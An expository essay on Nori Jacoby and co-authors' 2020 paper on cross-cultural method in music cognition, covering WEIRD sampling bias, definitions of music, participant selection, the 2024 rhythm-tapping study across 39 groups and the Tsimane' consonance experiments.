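# Nori Jacoby and co-authors on method in cross-cultural music cognition

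## The 2020 paper and the problem it addresses

Music cognition is the psychological study of how people perceive, remember and make music. Its researchers want to describe human beings in general, but most of their evidence comes from Western listeners hearing Western music. In February 2020, Nori Jacoby, Elizabeth Hellmuth Margulis and eighteen colleagues addressed this problem in *Cross-Cultural Work in Music Cognition*, published in the journal *Music Perception*. The paper describes what had gone wrong and advises psychologists on how to work across cultures. Its advice came out of a several-day workshop in October 2018 at the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics in Frankfurt. Jacoby and Margulis contributed equally as first authors. Their co-authors include psychologists and ethnomusicologists, who study music in its social setting, mainly through fieldwork and long acquaintance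 with a community. It is a position paper and reports no new experiment, so its recommendations rest on arguments and earlier studies.

Jacoby is now an assistant professor of psychology at Cornell University. According to the University of Cambridge's *Nori Jacoby* profile, he uses machine learning, large online experiments and fieldwork to study how culture and experience shape perception. In his fieldwork, he asks people to tap or sing in response to what they hear. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Cross-Cultural Perception* project has used such tasks with Malian drummers, Bulgarian folk musicians and players of Uruguayan candombe drumming.

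### A narrow base of evidence

The 2020 paper starts from a criticism that the psychologists Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) made of their whole discipline in *The weirdest people in the world?* They coined the label WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) for the societies that supply most participants in psychology research. They complained that researchers publish broad claims about human psychology based on such samples, and so assume, often without saying it, that populations hardly differ or that these "standard subjects" can represent everyone else.

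By the 2010 count, 96% of samples in psychology came from countries with 12% of the world's people. Henrich and colleagues also gathered results suggesting that WEIRD people are often at one end of the range of human variation, so findings from them may not hold for other people. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The illusion is strongest in WEIRD societies, and researchers in the 1960s found foragers who did not see it at all.

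The inventors of the label "WEIRD" meant it to raise consciousness and warned against turning it into a scientific category. The encyclopedia compares dividing the world into WEIRD and non-WEIRD to discovering penguins and then grouping cobras, robins and octopuses together as non-penguins. A researcher who knows only that two societies are non-WEIRD knows almost nothing about what they share.

Jacoby and colleagues find the same bias in three aspects of music psychology research. Researchers almost always recruit participants from WEIRD societies, and they usually take their experimental materials from Western music. The constructs they investigate, meaning the abilities or features a study sets out to measure, also tend to matter more in Western music than elsewhere. Jacoby and colleagues give the example of harmonic progressions, the sequences of chords that lead a listener used to Western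 music to expect certain chords to follow others.

Recruiting more widely does not by itself remove the bias in constructs, so the bias is easy to miss. Suppose a psychologist takes a test of chord expectations to a community whose music has no chord progressions. The listeners will probably do badly, but their scores will mainly show that they did not grow up with chord progressions and will reveal little about how they hear their own music. Medin and Bennis, replying to Henrich and colleagues, argued that if psychology had begun with Chinese rice farmers studying their own community and then exporting their tests, the rice farmers would now look like the outliers and WEIRD people would look more like everybody else. On this view, some of the oddity of WEIRD people is an artefact of who wrote the tests. In *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, Baumard and Sperber (2010) suggested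 that people in different places may play economic games differently because they interpret the situation differently, without any deep psychological difference between them. Neither reply defends narrow samples, but both make it harder to say what a difference between two groups means.

The 2020 paper gives no figures to support its diagnosis of music psychology. Jakubowski, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) later provided some in *Participant and Musical Diversity in Music Psychology Research*. They coded 1,360 articles published between 2010 and 2022 in three specialist journals, including *Music Perception*. Of the 1,411 participant samples for which the articles named the country of data collection, 1,251 (89%) came from WEIRD countries. Of the 1,047 studies that used any music, 71% used only Western music. Even when the researchers worked outside WEIRD countries, 59% of studies used Western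 music. The share of samples from WEIRD countries fell slowly over the period but was still above 80% in 2022, while the reliance on Western music barely changed.

These numbers support what Jacoby and colleagues wrote about participants and materials. Jakubowski and colleagues had to sort countries into the two categories that the inventors of the label disliked, but the results hardly changed when they tried other classifications. The bias in constructs remains a matter of judgment, because the survey recorded each article's keywords, which show what topics people study, but not whether the concepts studied make sense outside Western music. In *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues found a similar over-reliance on Western participants in five psychology journals from 2021 to 2023.

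Jacoby and colleagues give two reasons why this bias matters even to a psychologist who is content to study Western listeners. One is that it distorts the account of human mechanisms. WEIRD populations may be unrepresentative in anything from basic visual perception to social cognition, so a theory of how "the listener" hears rhythm or pitch may describe only how a particular kind of listener hears them.

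Some questions also can't be answered without comparing cultures, such as where music comes from, how it relates to language, and how much musical practices vary around the world. Even a perfect study of ten thousand Americans would leave these open, because the participants would share both a human biology and a broadly similar musical upbringing, and the data couldn't separate the effects of the two.

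Comparison also requires more than a second group of listeners. If American and Indian listeners both hear Western songs and respond differently, the cause could be familiarity with the songs or some wider difference in how the groups listen. The designs that Jacoby and colleagues list include the full factorial one, in which every group of listeners hears every group's music. A researcher can then check whether each group simply does better with its own music.

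### Two disciplines with a common past

Before giving any advice, Jacoby and colleagues recount how earlier scholars tried to compare the world's musics and how ethnomusicology formed in opposition to those attempts. This history largely explains why psychologists and ethnomusicologists found it hard to trust each other's methods.

Comparative musicology began in the late nineteenth century. Carl Stumpf, Erich Moritz von Hornbostel and others were inspired by Gestalt psychology, which studied how the mind organises sensations into wholes, and looked for the origins of music and for features common to all music. At that time, the approaches that later became music psychology and ethnomusicology were closely linked. The comparativists insisted on the value of non-Western music that other Europeans had dismissed, but they worked within Western scientific frameworks, and critics have accused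 them of perpetuating the ideologies of the imperial powers.

The early comparativists' methods also had weaknesses. In *Toward a New Comparative Musicology* (2013), Patrick Savage, later a co-author of the 2020 paper, and Brown called for a revival of the field but conceded that its early practitioners often picked a few songs from very distant regions to fit what they already believed. In the 1960s, Alan Lomax's Cantometrics project, a scheme for classifying the world's songs, still used units as broad as "Old Europe" and "Arctic Asia" and relied on the idea that one representative song or style could capture a culture's repertoire.

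In 1955 a group of scholars influenced by American cultural anthropology founded the Society for Ethnomusicology, in explicit opposition to comparative musicology. They favoured detailed study of a single community, with the researcher taking part in its life. Their axiom was cultural relativism, the principle that a practice should be understood in its own society's terms. Locke, an ethnomusicologist responding to Savage and Brown, insists that this was more than a change of name, and counts anti-imperialism and activism for cultural diversity among the founders' motives. From the 1970s to the early 1990s, many of the humanities and social sciences examined their own colonial origins. Ethnomusicologists came out of that period wary of universal claims and inclined to treat all knowledge as partial and local.

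Music psychology never had such a reckoning, and its researchers kept looking for general laws. To an ethnomusicologist, a psychologist who arrives with headphones to test for universals can seem to be repeating the old comparative work with better equipment. But ethnomusicology's studies of single communities, which put meaning, gender and power ahead of scales and rhythms, give a psychologist little to compare. Savage and Brown object that the old questions about evolution and universals went unanswered.

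Scholars who dwell on difference can also go wrong. Jacoby and colleagues cite Kofi Agawu, a scholar of African music, who saw in that habit a subconscious wish to put African music in a separate sphere "where it can complete Europe's lack".

Jacoby and his co-authors make a fairly modest request here, that psychologists know this history, including the imperialism behind it. Otherwise, psychologists cannot predict how colleagues and the public will take their statements. Knowing this history has not settled the dispute. Savage, Jacoby, Margulis and colleagues (2023), in *The Science-Music Borderlands*, report that some scholars praise large international collaborations in music science, while others worry that using scientific methods to search for "universals" reinforces old hierarchies.

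### What counts as music

Anyone who wants to generalise about music across cultures has to define music without relying on one culture's idea of it. Some ethnomusicologists doubt this is possible, and the examples in the 2020 paper show why.

Muslims do not generally regard the adhan, the call to prayer, as music, though its delivery is highly aesthetic and it shares tonal structures with maqam, the system of melodic modes in Arabic and related traditions. An outsider would readily call it music. The Kaluli of Papua New Guinea regard birdsong and music as deeply interconnected. The English word "music" is therefore too broad when an outsider applies it to the adhan, and arguably too narrow when a psychologist working with the Kaluli excludes birdsong. *Musicality in human vocal communication* adds the Igbo term *nkwa*, which covers dancing as well as singing and playing instruments, so a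 psychologist who plays Igbo listeners a sound file leaves out part of what the term means.

Many studies open by saying that music exists everywhere, but Jacoby and colleagues point out that they often give no evidence. Whether the claim is true depends partly on what the researcher counts as music. People within one society may also disagree about what they are hearing, and a single person may have no settled view.

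Some scholars make do with working definitions. The best known of those the paper lists is the ethnomusicologist John Blacking's "humanly organized sound". It is useful for separating music from noise but works less well for the cases above, because it includes the adhan and ordinary speech but excludes birdsong. Savage, who has since written a book on comparing the world's musics, still calls a precise definition "close to impossible" in his University of Auckland profile, *Patrick Savage* (2026).

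Henkjan Honing, another of the twenty authors, instead separates musicality from music. In *Without it no music*, Honing, ten Cate and colleagues (2015) define musicality as a natural, spontaneously developing trait based on and limited by biology and cognition, and music as the social and cultural construct that people build on that trait. With this distinction, a psychologist can ask whether people in two places can pick out a regular beat without first settling whether either group would call the result music. Researchers can also make comparisons with other species, which may have some of the capacities without having music in this sense. In a later preprint, *What makes us musical animals*, Honing argues that comparing the structure of music across cultures is of limited use in separating culture from biology, and that researchers should study musicality directly.

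The distinction between music and musicality mostly shifts the difficulty elsewhere. The 2020 paper, summarising Honing, describes musicality as the set of biological capacities that let people produce and perceive sounds *as music*, so the definition still relies on the troublesome word "music". Any adult an experimenter tests has also already been trained by some culture. The distinction is most useful for clarifying the aim of a study. Researchers asking about biology need to control for differences in musical custom, while those asking about culture are trying to explain them.

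Without first settling on a definition, Jacoby and colleagues recommend studying features found in most of the world's musics but few of its languages: discrete pitches, evenly spaced beats, performance in groups and extensive repetition. These are good candidates for something basic to human musicality because their prevalence distinguishes them from local customs and their rarity in speech distinguishes them from language. They are only candidates, since a feature might also have become widespread through contact. Savage and Brown list shared genes as one explanation of a musical universal, but they also describe how neighbouring peoples pick up musical styles from each other.

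The authors also recommend the opposite strategy, studying rare cases, as evolutionary biologists have long done. Malian dance drumming, for example, challenges the idea that the mind needs an even grid to keep time, which a theorist might infer from the predominance of evenly spaced patterns in the world's metres. Malian musicians divide the beat into parts of unequal length. If they do so routinely, evenness is a common habit rather than a requirement of human timing. One well-documented exception can show this, while a hundred more traditions with even metres could not. Balinese gamelan, the music of the island's percussion orchestras, has a cyclical structure, which poses a similar problem for theorists who assume that all music is structured hierarchically.

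Neither strategy works without some knowledge of how much musical practices and concepts vary, and the authors admit that little systematic information exists. They suggest gathering it through new fieldwork with interviews and participant observation, syntheses of the many existing ethnographies, and controlled experiments in several cultures. Fieldworkers and experimenters would have to use each other's results, which is hard while each group doubts the other's methods.

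The paper covers four topics: music and musicality; culture, which the authors refuse to equate with nationality or ethnicity; ethics; and paradigms and methods. For each topic, they describe the issues and then make recommendations, many of which they consider relevant to all music research. They hesitated to publish before holding workshops with a more diverse group than their own, but decided to go ahead. They described the paper as "a departure point for further thought", not an exhaustive checklist or set of guidelines.

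## Choosing participants and defining culture

Jacoby and colleagues consider country a poor guide for psychologists deciding whom to test beyond Western listeners, although choosing by country is the easiest plan. In their account, a culture builds up over time as people pass on knowledge, skills, habits of perception, objects and values by listening, imitating and teaching. This happens in families, professions and nations, and among the followers of a musical style. Such groups rarely have clear edges, and one person can belong to several, or only partly to any one.

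Labels such as "Balinese" or "North American" cover people whose musical lives differ by gender, class, place and teacher. Psychologists have used region, language, citizenship and self-reported identity as operational definitions of culture, meaning definitions that a study can record. The same people can be grouped differently depending on which definition is used. For example, a student in Istanbul who listens mostly to international pop may have the same citizenship as a folk musician from Izmir but listening habits closer to those of a student in Boston.

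Jacoby and colleagues want researchers who define "culture" by what a person has grown up hearing to state which musical experience they assume participants share, and to allow that participants have had others. They admit that exposure is hard to measure, because people have always picked up music from their neighbours and now also hear it through global media. But other researchers can at least check a stated assumption, for example by asking participants whether they grew up dancing to seven-beat rhythms.

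Jacoby and his co-authors want ethnographers, sociologists or members of the community to help define the groups and choose the musical examples, since even a small community has many styles. They suggest deliberately varying the examples, for instance by sampling songs for babies, dances and rituals.

Cross-cultural research on these terms doesn't require travel. Musicians in New York play in separate scenes for classical music, jazz, punk and electronic noise. In one ethnically mixed city, a researcher can find people who have danced to Afro-Cuban rhythms all their lives, studied them in a college course, heard them in clubs or on the radio, or never heard them at all. These groups differ in their exposure to the rhythms but have much else in common, which would not be true of groups from Havana and Helsinki.

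### Who counts as a musician

Music psychologists usually identify experts by formal training, often counted in years, but that measure is useless in some places. For example, a drummer in Bamako who learned through a long apprenticeship might score zero on a question about conservatory study. Jacoby and colleagues recommend asking instead whether people earn a significant part of their income from music, spend much of their time on it or served an apprenticeship. Researchers can combine the answers with a direct measure of skill, such as accuracy in tapping or singing.

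Their model is *Rhythmic Prototypes Across Cultures* (Polak, Jacoby and colleagues, 2018), which asked musicians in Mali, Bulgaria and Germany to tap along with simple two-part rhythms. The researchers recruited people who saw themselves as specialised players and were recognised as such by others, performed in public, and made much of their living from playing or were about to. These criteria fitted both German conservatory students and professional drummers in urban Mali. The researchers offered the criteria as a recruiting aid and did not claim to define musicianship for all cultures.

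Polak and colleagues were equally cautious about culture, which they tied to social learning. They treated country of residence as "only a rough proxy" for the musical surroundings that interested them. In Bulgaria they recruited one group of traditional musicians and another trained in Western classical music, to see variation within the country too.

Jacoby and colleagues add that researchers should be willing to redraw a group when fieldwork shows that they drew it badly. This is sensible but risky, because a researcher who redraws groups after seeing the results can produce a difference that the original groups would not have shown. Jacoby and colleagues do not discuss this risk. Readers need to know when and why the researcher changed the groups.

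### Which groups, and how many

The 2020 paper gives no rule for deciding how many cultures a study needs, how many people to test in each, or what mix of ages and occupations would be enough.

Scientists normally want a sample that represents the population they are generalising about. In their 2023 chapter of *The Science-Music Borderlands*, Savage, Jacoby, Margulis and their co-authors returned to sampling and asked what it means for one group of humans to represent another when people vary so much within each. Adding groups from outside WEIRD societies doesn't solve the problem, and may make it worse if researchers treat each group as uniform. If a team tests thirty people from one valley and labels them "African" in its results, readers may form a false belief about the whole continent.

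Age, gender, race and musicianship also vary within every society, and researchers often cannot control for all of them. Jacoby and his co-authors therefore ask researchers to document and justify whom they included, a more modest requirement than a representative sample. Their example is a rhythm study that Jacoby was then leading, in which the team recruited people with extensive training in local traditions alongside people with Western training or none.

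### A game of telephone with rhythms

In *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music* (2024), Jacoby, Polak and colleagues asked which expectations about rhythm people share across the world and which depend on the music around them. The method comes from Jacoby and McDermott's *Integer Ratio Priors on Musical Rhythm Revealed Cross-culturally by Iterated Reproduction* (2017). In that study, US listeners and the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of lowland Bolivia, both drifted towards rhythms built on simple whole-number ratios, though MIT News reported that the two groups favoured different ones. A comparison of only two societies could not show whether the Tsimane' were unusual.

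The task works like the game of telephone. A computer picks three random time intervals, each at least 300 milliseconds long and together adding up to 2,000, and plays them as a cycle of clicks, repeated ten times. The participant taps once for every click. Software averages the intervals between the taps, and the result becomes the next rhythm. After five rounds, the computer starts again with a new random rhythm, called a seed. In the face-to-face sessions, participants worked through 10 to 30 seeds, about 22 on average.

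People's reproductions are slightly wrong, and the errors lean in consistent directions. One explanation is that listeners combine what they hear with a prior, an expectation about which rhythms are likely. Near a single favoured rhythm, a simple version of this idea gives

reproduction = favoured interval + k × (heard interval − favoured interval),

where k lies between 0 and 1. The weaker the listener's trust in what they heard, the smaller k is. Each round shrinks the remaining gap by the same factor, so after five rounds only k⁵ of it is left.

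As an illustration with invented numbers, take a listener who favours 1:1:2, which in this task means 500, 500 and 1,000 milliseconds, and set k at 0.6:

| Round | First interval (ms) | Second interval (ms) | Third interval (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 600 | 440 | 960 |
| 1 | 560 | 464 | 976 |
| 2 | 536 | 478 | 986 |
| 3 | 522 | 487 | 991 |
| 4 | 513 | 492 | 995 |
| 5 | 508 | 495 | 997 |

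Real taps are noisier than this, and a different seed may drift to a different rhythm. If the theory is right, the fifth reproduction behaves like a random draw from the listener's prior. The researchers pool a group's final reproductions to map the rhythms that group leans towards. The method doesn't assume that whole-number ratios matter, so a group could have shown no peaks, or peaks at other ratios.

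The team tested 923 people, 792 face to face and 131 online, in 39 groups across 15 countries. Among them were Tsimane' villagers, Boston students, candombe drummers in Montevideo, villagers in Sagele in Mali who dance at local weddings, and residents of Dong minority villages in southwestern China. To classify musicians, the researchers adapted the 2018 criteria into three questions, about earning money from music, training (including apprenticeship) and playing in public. In six countries they also accepted people who met only the training and public playing criteria. In Stockholm, some recruits thought of themselves mainly as dancers and others mainly as musicians. All did both, and the researchers kept them as one group.

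### What the groups shared and where they differed

Every group's reproductions clustered around a limited set of rhythms at or near small-integer ratios, which the researchers defined as combinations of 1, 2 and 3. The range they tested contains 22 such rhythms, so random tapping would often land near one. To allow for this, the researchers also measured how close the reproductions came to random sets of 22 points. In all 39 groups, the reproductions were closer to the integer ratios than expected by chance. All groups had peaks at 1:1:1, the even rhythm, and at 1:1:2.

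The weight on other ratios varied a good deal, most of all for 3:3:2 (750, 750 and 500 milliseconds), which is common in African and Afro-diasporic music. It was strongest among the Sagele dancers, and it featured prominently in 46% of the excerpts that the researchers recorded from their repertoire. Traditional musicians in Turkey, Bulgaria and Botswana leaned towards 2:2:3, which also occurs in their music. The Malian groups had a peak at 7:2:3, which the drummers among them recognised as the pattern of a popular dance piece called Maraka.

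It remains unclear whether the shared peaks are innate. Jacoby and colleagues note that listeners' responses may simply reflect the music around them, and that whole-number ratios may be common in this music for other reasons, such as the periodic way people move.

The results from Mali support the earlier warning about nationality. Drummers, dancers and university students there speak nearly the same set of languages, yet the drummers' and dancers' priors gave much more weight to 3:3:2 than the students' did. Students in Japan and South Korea did not differ detectably from students in the United States. A study that defined culture by nationality or native language would have wrongly grouped the Malian participants together and separated the students in these three countries.

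Musical expertise affected participants' priors less than exposure did. Musicians tapped more precisely than non-musicians in 20 of 21 comparisons within a country, so the recruiting criteria did identify a real difference in skill. But in South Korea, Japan and the United States, people who played Western music had priors much like those of students who did not play, although the difference in Japan was close to significant. In the places where musicians' priors did differ, such as Mali and Uruguay, the musicians specialised in a tradition with its own rhythms. Researchers studying this kind of expectation should pay more attention to what participants have heard than to how well they play.

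The authors use "Western" for people from Western Europe or North America, say that the contrast with "non-Western" reflects the history of the field, and ask readers not to take it as an endorsement. But in one analysis, which used each group's prior to predict how Western-trained musicians sort rhythms into categories, they counted students from Mali, Turkey and Japan as Western and Swedish folk musicians as non-Western. This grouping is plainly wrong geographically but quite reasonable as a guess about who grew up with which rhythms, which shows that the geographical label contributed little to the analysis.

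Another caveat about the word "prior" is that tapping involves the hand as well as the ear, so the drift could come partly from movements that people find easy. There is decent evidence that perception matters. In US participants, the results are much the same when people repeat a syllable instead of tapping, and listeners find it harder to tell rhythms apart near a peak, as expected if the peak shapes what they hear. The authors do not think they can rule out a contribution from movement, but they argue that the measurement matters either way, because people pass music on by hearing and reproducing it.

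Later work has not settled the matter. The brain-imaging study *Cortico-striatal network architecture shapes rhythmic biases in music* links individual differences in rhythmic biases to connections between the cortex and the striatum, a deep brain region involved in movement and timing, but its participants also responded by tapping. Guenne, Tchechmedjiev and colleagues (2026) had Indian and French participants tap to a plain metronome. The two groups were similarly steady and had similar speed limits, but their average timing error differed, so tapping should not be assumed to be culturally neutral. This difference probably has little effect on the 2024 results, because a person who taps consistently early still leaves the right intervals between taps.

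### Students and online volunteers

University students and online workers are cheap to recruit in many countries, and a study that uses them can look international. The researchers included such groups partly to find out what a study misses by relying on them. They measured the distance between two groups' priors on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). They then tested whether student groups in different countries were closer to each other, and to Boston students, than non-student groups from the same countries were. They made the same comparisons for online groups.

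| Comparison with non-student or non-online groups | How much smaller the average distance was | 95% confidence interval | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student groups, from each other | 0.039 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 1.06 |
| Online groups, from each other | 0.047 | 0.02 to 0.07 | 1.46 |
| Student groups, from Boston students | 0.027 | 0.009 to 0.05 | 2.7 |
| Online groups, from Boston students | 0.032 | 0.002 to 0.07 | 1.86 |

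The raw differences look small, but distances near 1 would not be expected because all groups share their main peaks. An effect size above 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The differences remained when the researchers kept only participants aged 20 to 40, which matters because students are young. Students and online participants also named more similar favourite genres than the other groups did. In MIT's *Exposure to different kinds of music influences how the brain interprets rhythm*, Jacoby says that with undergraduates alone "you vastly underestimate the diversity that you see otherwise".

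How far this generalises depends on who was in the comparison groups. The student analysis compared eight student groups with twelve others, seven of which were made up of musicians who specialised in a local style or in jazz. It included ordinary non-students only from the United States and Bolivia. A master candombe drummer is likely to differ more from a Montevideo student than a Montevideo bus driver would, so the figures may exaggerate the gap between students and other people in their countries. Bolivia offers a better contrast, with four non-musician groups ranging from city dwellers to Tsimane' villagers.

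The online evidence is thinner because it rests on three groups, from the United States, Brazil and India, and the only Brazilians in the comparison were percussionists from one Afro-Brazilian tradition in Recife. The test of how close these groups were to Boston students also included the American online group, which makes a positive result easier to get. All online participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and had to speak English and own a laptop. Of the 1,303 people who began, only 131 remained in the analysis. Most of the others were excluded because their equipment or recorded taps failed the technical checks. These filters probably favour people with good access to global media, which the authors suggest as one explanation for the similarity but did not test.

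Even with these limits, the result is a serious problem for researchers who argue from convenience samples that people everywhere hear alike. Testing only students in eight countries would have revealed the peaks at whole-number ratios, but it would also have made the ratios that Americans favour look far more universal than they are. Eva Amsen points out in Undark's *Including Globally Diverse Groups Improves Music Research* that other fields that rely on human volunteers recruit the same kinds of people.

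The researchers chose groups deliberately, using what ethnomusicologists already knew about local rhythms. They considered sampling evenly across geography or language families, but argued that globalisation would fill such a sample with relatively Western-like listeners, so they would need many more groups to find the same diversity. Deliberate selection is a good way to test a claim of universality, because each group may provide a counterexample. However, a sample of 39 groups chosen this way cannot show how common any particular prior is among the world's people.

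The finding also complicates a recommendation in *The Science-Music Borderlands*, where Savage, Jacoby, Margulis and their co-authors advise offering online participation when feasible "to enhance accessibility and diversity". Online testing reaches people whom a travelling researcher cannot, but whether it adds diversity depends on who signs up, and English-speaking laptop owners on Mechanical Turk seem to add little. An experiment run on phones in local languages might do better, but the 2024 study had no group tested this way.

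## How researchers' assumptions can bias a study

Even with the right participants, a study can go wrong if they answer a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. Jacoby and colleagues, who don't treat experimenter bias as a separate topic, describe researchers as "culturally situated actors" whose background shapes which questions they ask, how they frame them and how they deal with participants. On this view, a psychologist's assumptions can enter a study through the question, the task, the materials and the interpretation of the results.

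### Where assumptions enter

The ethnomusicologist David McAllester began his fieldwork with the Navajo of the southwestern United States in 1950 and 1951 with a mistaken assumption. In his 1954 account, quoted by Jones (2020), he had planned to study secular music and leave religious music for later, but found that for the Navajo all music was religious. The most nearly secular songs came from the Enemy Way, a ceremony that protects people from the ghosts of outsiders. Navajo also had no general word for "music" or "musical instrument". To ask about instruments, he had to mention that some people beat a drum when they sing, and then ask "what other things are used like that?"

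People also misunderstood McAllester's tasks. He asked, "How do you feel when you hear a drum?" to learn about aesthetic responses. But the Navajo rarely heard a drum outside the public songs of the Enemy Way, and anyone who felt dizzy at that ceremony took it as a sign that they needed to be a patient in one themselves. Most people therefore thought he was asking about their health.

Jacoby and colleagues mention this case in one sentence, as a warning about seemingly simple questions. The mistake is easy to miss because the question is easy to translate and the answers seem sensible. A man who says he feels fine means that he is healthy, but a psychologist could record that he mildly enjoys drumming and never notice the error. The misunderstanding would be even harder to detect if he answered with a number on a rating scale.

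Psychologists also often play people a piece of music and ask which emotion it expresses. Jacoby and colleagues consider this a problem if nobody has established that people in that community use music to express emotions. Even if they use it mainly for healing, listeners who must choose between "happy", "sad" and "afraid" will pick one, perhaps by speed or loudness, and may even agree with listeners in Berlin. This would show that both groups can match sounds to emotion words, but not that the music expresses emotion for the people who make it. When McAllester asked traditional Navajo how they liked a song, they thought about its purpose rather than its sound.

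Researchers usually record such judgments on a Likert scale, a row of steps between two opposite adjectives such as "pleasant" and "unpleasant". To use it as intended, a person has to think of the two words as ends of one line and place the sound somewhere along it. Jacoby and colleagues, citing the linguists Evans and Levinson, write that this habit is not found in all cultures. People without it might use only the two ends, and their average rating would then look like a moderate liking that none of them had expressed.

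Jacoby and colleagues single out written notation as a study material that can introduce bias. A notation that emphasises pitch can leave out ornament and timbre, which are important in Indian music. Recordings can also mislead. McAllester once asked a Navajo singer why he was not singing naturally, meaning loud and high, and the man said he was afraid the recording machine could not stand it. An experimenter who used that recording as an example of typical Navajo singing would be testing listeners on a performance the singer had altered for the machine.

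A researcher can misread the results of even a well-run session. Broesch, Crittenden and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating cross-cultural research*, describe a test of self-recognition in which an experimenter secretly marks a child's forehead and watches whether the child uses a mirror to remove the mark. Children in WEIRD societies usually do so by 18 months. When a team led by Broesch ran the test in other cultures, only 2 of 82 children aged one to six passed. It is hard to believe that the other 80 did not recognize their own reflections, so the test probably also measures something else, such as whether a child feels free to touch the mark in front of a stranger.

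### Checking that people understand the scale

Jacoby and colleagues suggest limiting rating scales to three or four steps, rather than abandoning them, so that each step can have its own adjective or picture. They also suggest running a control experiment to check that participants understand the scale. As an example of such a control, they cite *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception* (McDermott, Schultz and colleagues, 2016). Jacoby helped to record and interview Tsimane' musicians for that study but was not an author.

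Western listeners find some combinations of notes pleasant (consonant) and others unpleasant (dissonant), and scientists have commonly assumed that this preference is biological. Tsimane' music, by all accounts, has no harmony, so McDermott and colleagues tested whether people who grew up without harmony shared the preference. Their first study included 64 Tsimane' villagers, 50 people from a Bolivian city and a Bolivian town, and 48 US residents. Participants listened over headphones and said aloud whether they liked or disliked each sound, and whether "a lot" or "a little". The experimenter wrote down the answers but could not steer them, because only the participants could hear the sounds.

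US residents clearly preferred consonant chords, and the Bolivian city- and town-dwellers had a weaker preference for them. The Tsimane' rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant. That result alone could have several explanations, so the researchers checked each one, some of them in a second study with 50 other Tsimane' and 47 US musicians.

| Other explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
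| The Tsimane' misunderstood the task or the scale | Rating recorded laughs and gasps | All groups preferred laughs, to a similar degree |
| They have no preferences among unfamiliar sounds | Rating smooth and rough synthetic tones | All groups preferred smooth tones |
| They cannot hear the difference | Judging whether a tone, mistuned on some trials, was one sound or two | The Tsimane' did worse than US musicians but well above chance |
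| The music was too foreign to them | Rating Tsimane' songs with an added second voice | No preference for consonance, but consistent preferences for some songs over others |

Jacoby and colleagues have in mind the laughter check, which shows that participants could tell "like" from "dislike". It is an easy test, because a listener who ignored the words "a lot" and "a little" would also pass. This hardly weakens the main result, since a real preference for consonance would show up in plain likes and dislikes too. The Tsimane' were also not answering at random, since their average ratings of two-note chords rose with the distance between the notes (a correlation of 0.94 for synthetic notes and 0.81 for sung ones). The US ratings showed no such trend.

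The third check shows that the Tsimane' indifference to dissonance does not come from poor hearing of the contrast. Those who scored in the top third on a version of the listening test could hear mistuning well and were still indifferent to dissonance.

*Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations* (2020), which Jacoby co-authored, again found a clear preference for consonance in US listeners but detected none in the Tsimane'. McPherson (2025) still cites both results as evidence of strong cultural influence. The two studies share several researchers, so a replication by an unconnected team would be useful.

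### What the remedies cost

Jacoby and colleagues point out that all research on music trades experimental control against ecological validity, meaning how closely an experiment resembles the situations that researchers want to explain. They do not assess their own remedies in terms of this trade-off, but each one has a drawback.

A four-step scale is coarse, so researchers need more trials or participants to detect small differences. Its labels may also differ in strength between languages, which weakens experimental control. Checks on understanding take up session time. McDermott and colleagues had so little time that each Tsimane' participant in the first study rated either synthetic or sung chords, while everyone else rated both.

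Piloting the materials with local experts would probably have caught the problem with McAllester's drum question before anyone was asked it. But if experts at each site reword the task, the sites are no longer running quite the same experiment. In their 2023 chapter of *The Science-Music Borderlands*, Savage, Jacoby, Margulis and their co-authors recommend standard protocols with local adaptations. They also suggest a bolder approach, in which researchers from several musical cultures could agree that singing or playing in tune matters in all of them, build a separate listening test from each culture's own music, and use statistical scoring to make the results comparable. In practice, such scoring usually needs either people who take both tests or some shared test items, which would themselves have to work in both cultures.

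Researchers can also avoid words by using a production task, such as Jacoby's tapping game. Participants tap or sing their responses, so the researcher doesn't have to translate any adjectives. But tapping doesn't reveal whether people like a rhythm or what they use it for, and few people make music alone with headphones on. Jacoby and colleagues argue that very simple materials can raise ecological validity, because rhythms of two or three intervals are building blocks of music around the world. This is a fair defence of using simple rhythms, but it doesn't justify having people tap alone with headphones on. Production tasks can also contain their own assumptions. McDermott and colleagues had to make their vocal harmonies on a computer because the Tsimane' generally do not sing in groups and could not sing or play in coordination when asked.

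Physiological measures such as heart rate don't depend on speech, but they are hard to interpret. A faster pulse may mean delight, fear or discomfort with the equipment, and wearing sensors makes the occasion less natural.

Since no single method is best, Jacoby and colleagues advise using several and checking whether they support the same conclusion (convergent validity). This makes the study longer, and agreement between the methods is weak evidence if they all share an assumption, for example that chords matter in a community's music.

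### Who is on the team

Someone who knows the community can often identify which assumptions need checking, which these methods cannot do. Jacoby and colleagues' ethical advice to work with people from the area under study can therefore also help researchers avoid errors. They suggest academics at local institutions, performers of the music, and people with no musical training but useful experience of the community, such as linguists or public health workers.

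Baker, Vuvan and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Racism and Equity Panel*, give an example from outside fieldwork. The Los Angeles rapper Open Mike Eagle worked with neuroscientists who were scanning the brains of freestyle rappers. Eagle and a friend helped design the ratings of how good each improvisation was, and Eagle became a co-author of the scientists' paper. He felt that the scientists had respected his expertise as well as they could, but he found the attempt to define quality "a little fraught".

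Local collaborators can also help researchers distinguish insider (emic) concepts, which a community itself uses, from outsider (etic) concepts, which researchers bring to it. Jacoby and colleagues want researchers to ask how closely the two correspond. McAllester's division between sacred and secular songs was an outsider concept, and Jones calls it a problem that McAllester created for himself. Navajo people first told McAllester that all their songs were sacred, but when he asked directly, nearly all of them felt that songs from the great ceremonies were more sacred than gambling songs. An outsider concept can therefore identify a real difference, even if people would not have sorted their songs that way unprompted.

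Jacoby and colleagues ask researchers to acknowledge collaborators by name, make them co-authors, or both, in return for their help. They also ask whether researchers pay participants for their time, pay fairly across sites, return recordings and share royalties. They want the community to receive the results and have a formal way to respond. They argue for this reciprocity because researchers build careers on other people's words and sounds. They also warn of harm after publication, since outsiders have sampled ethnomusicologists' recordings without permission.

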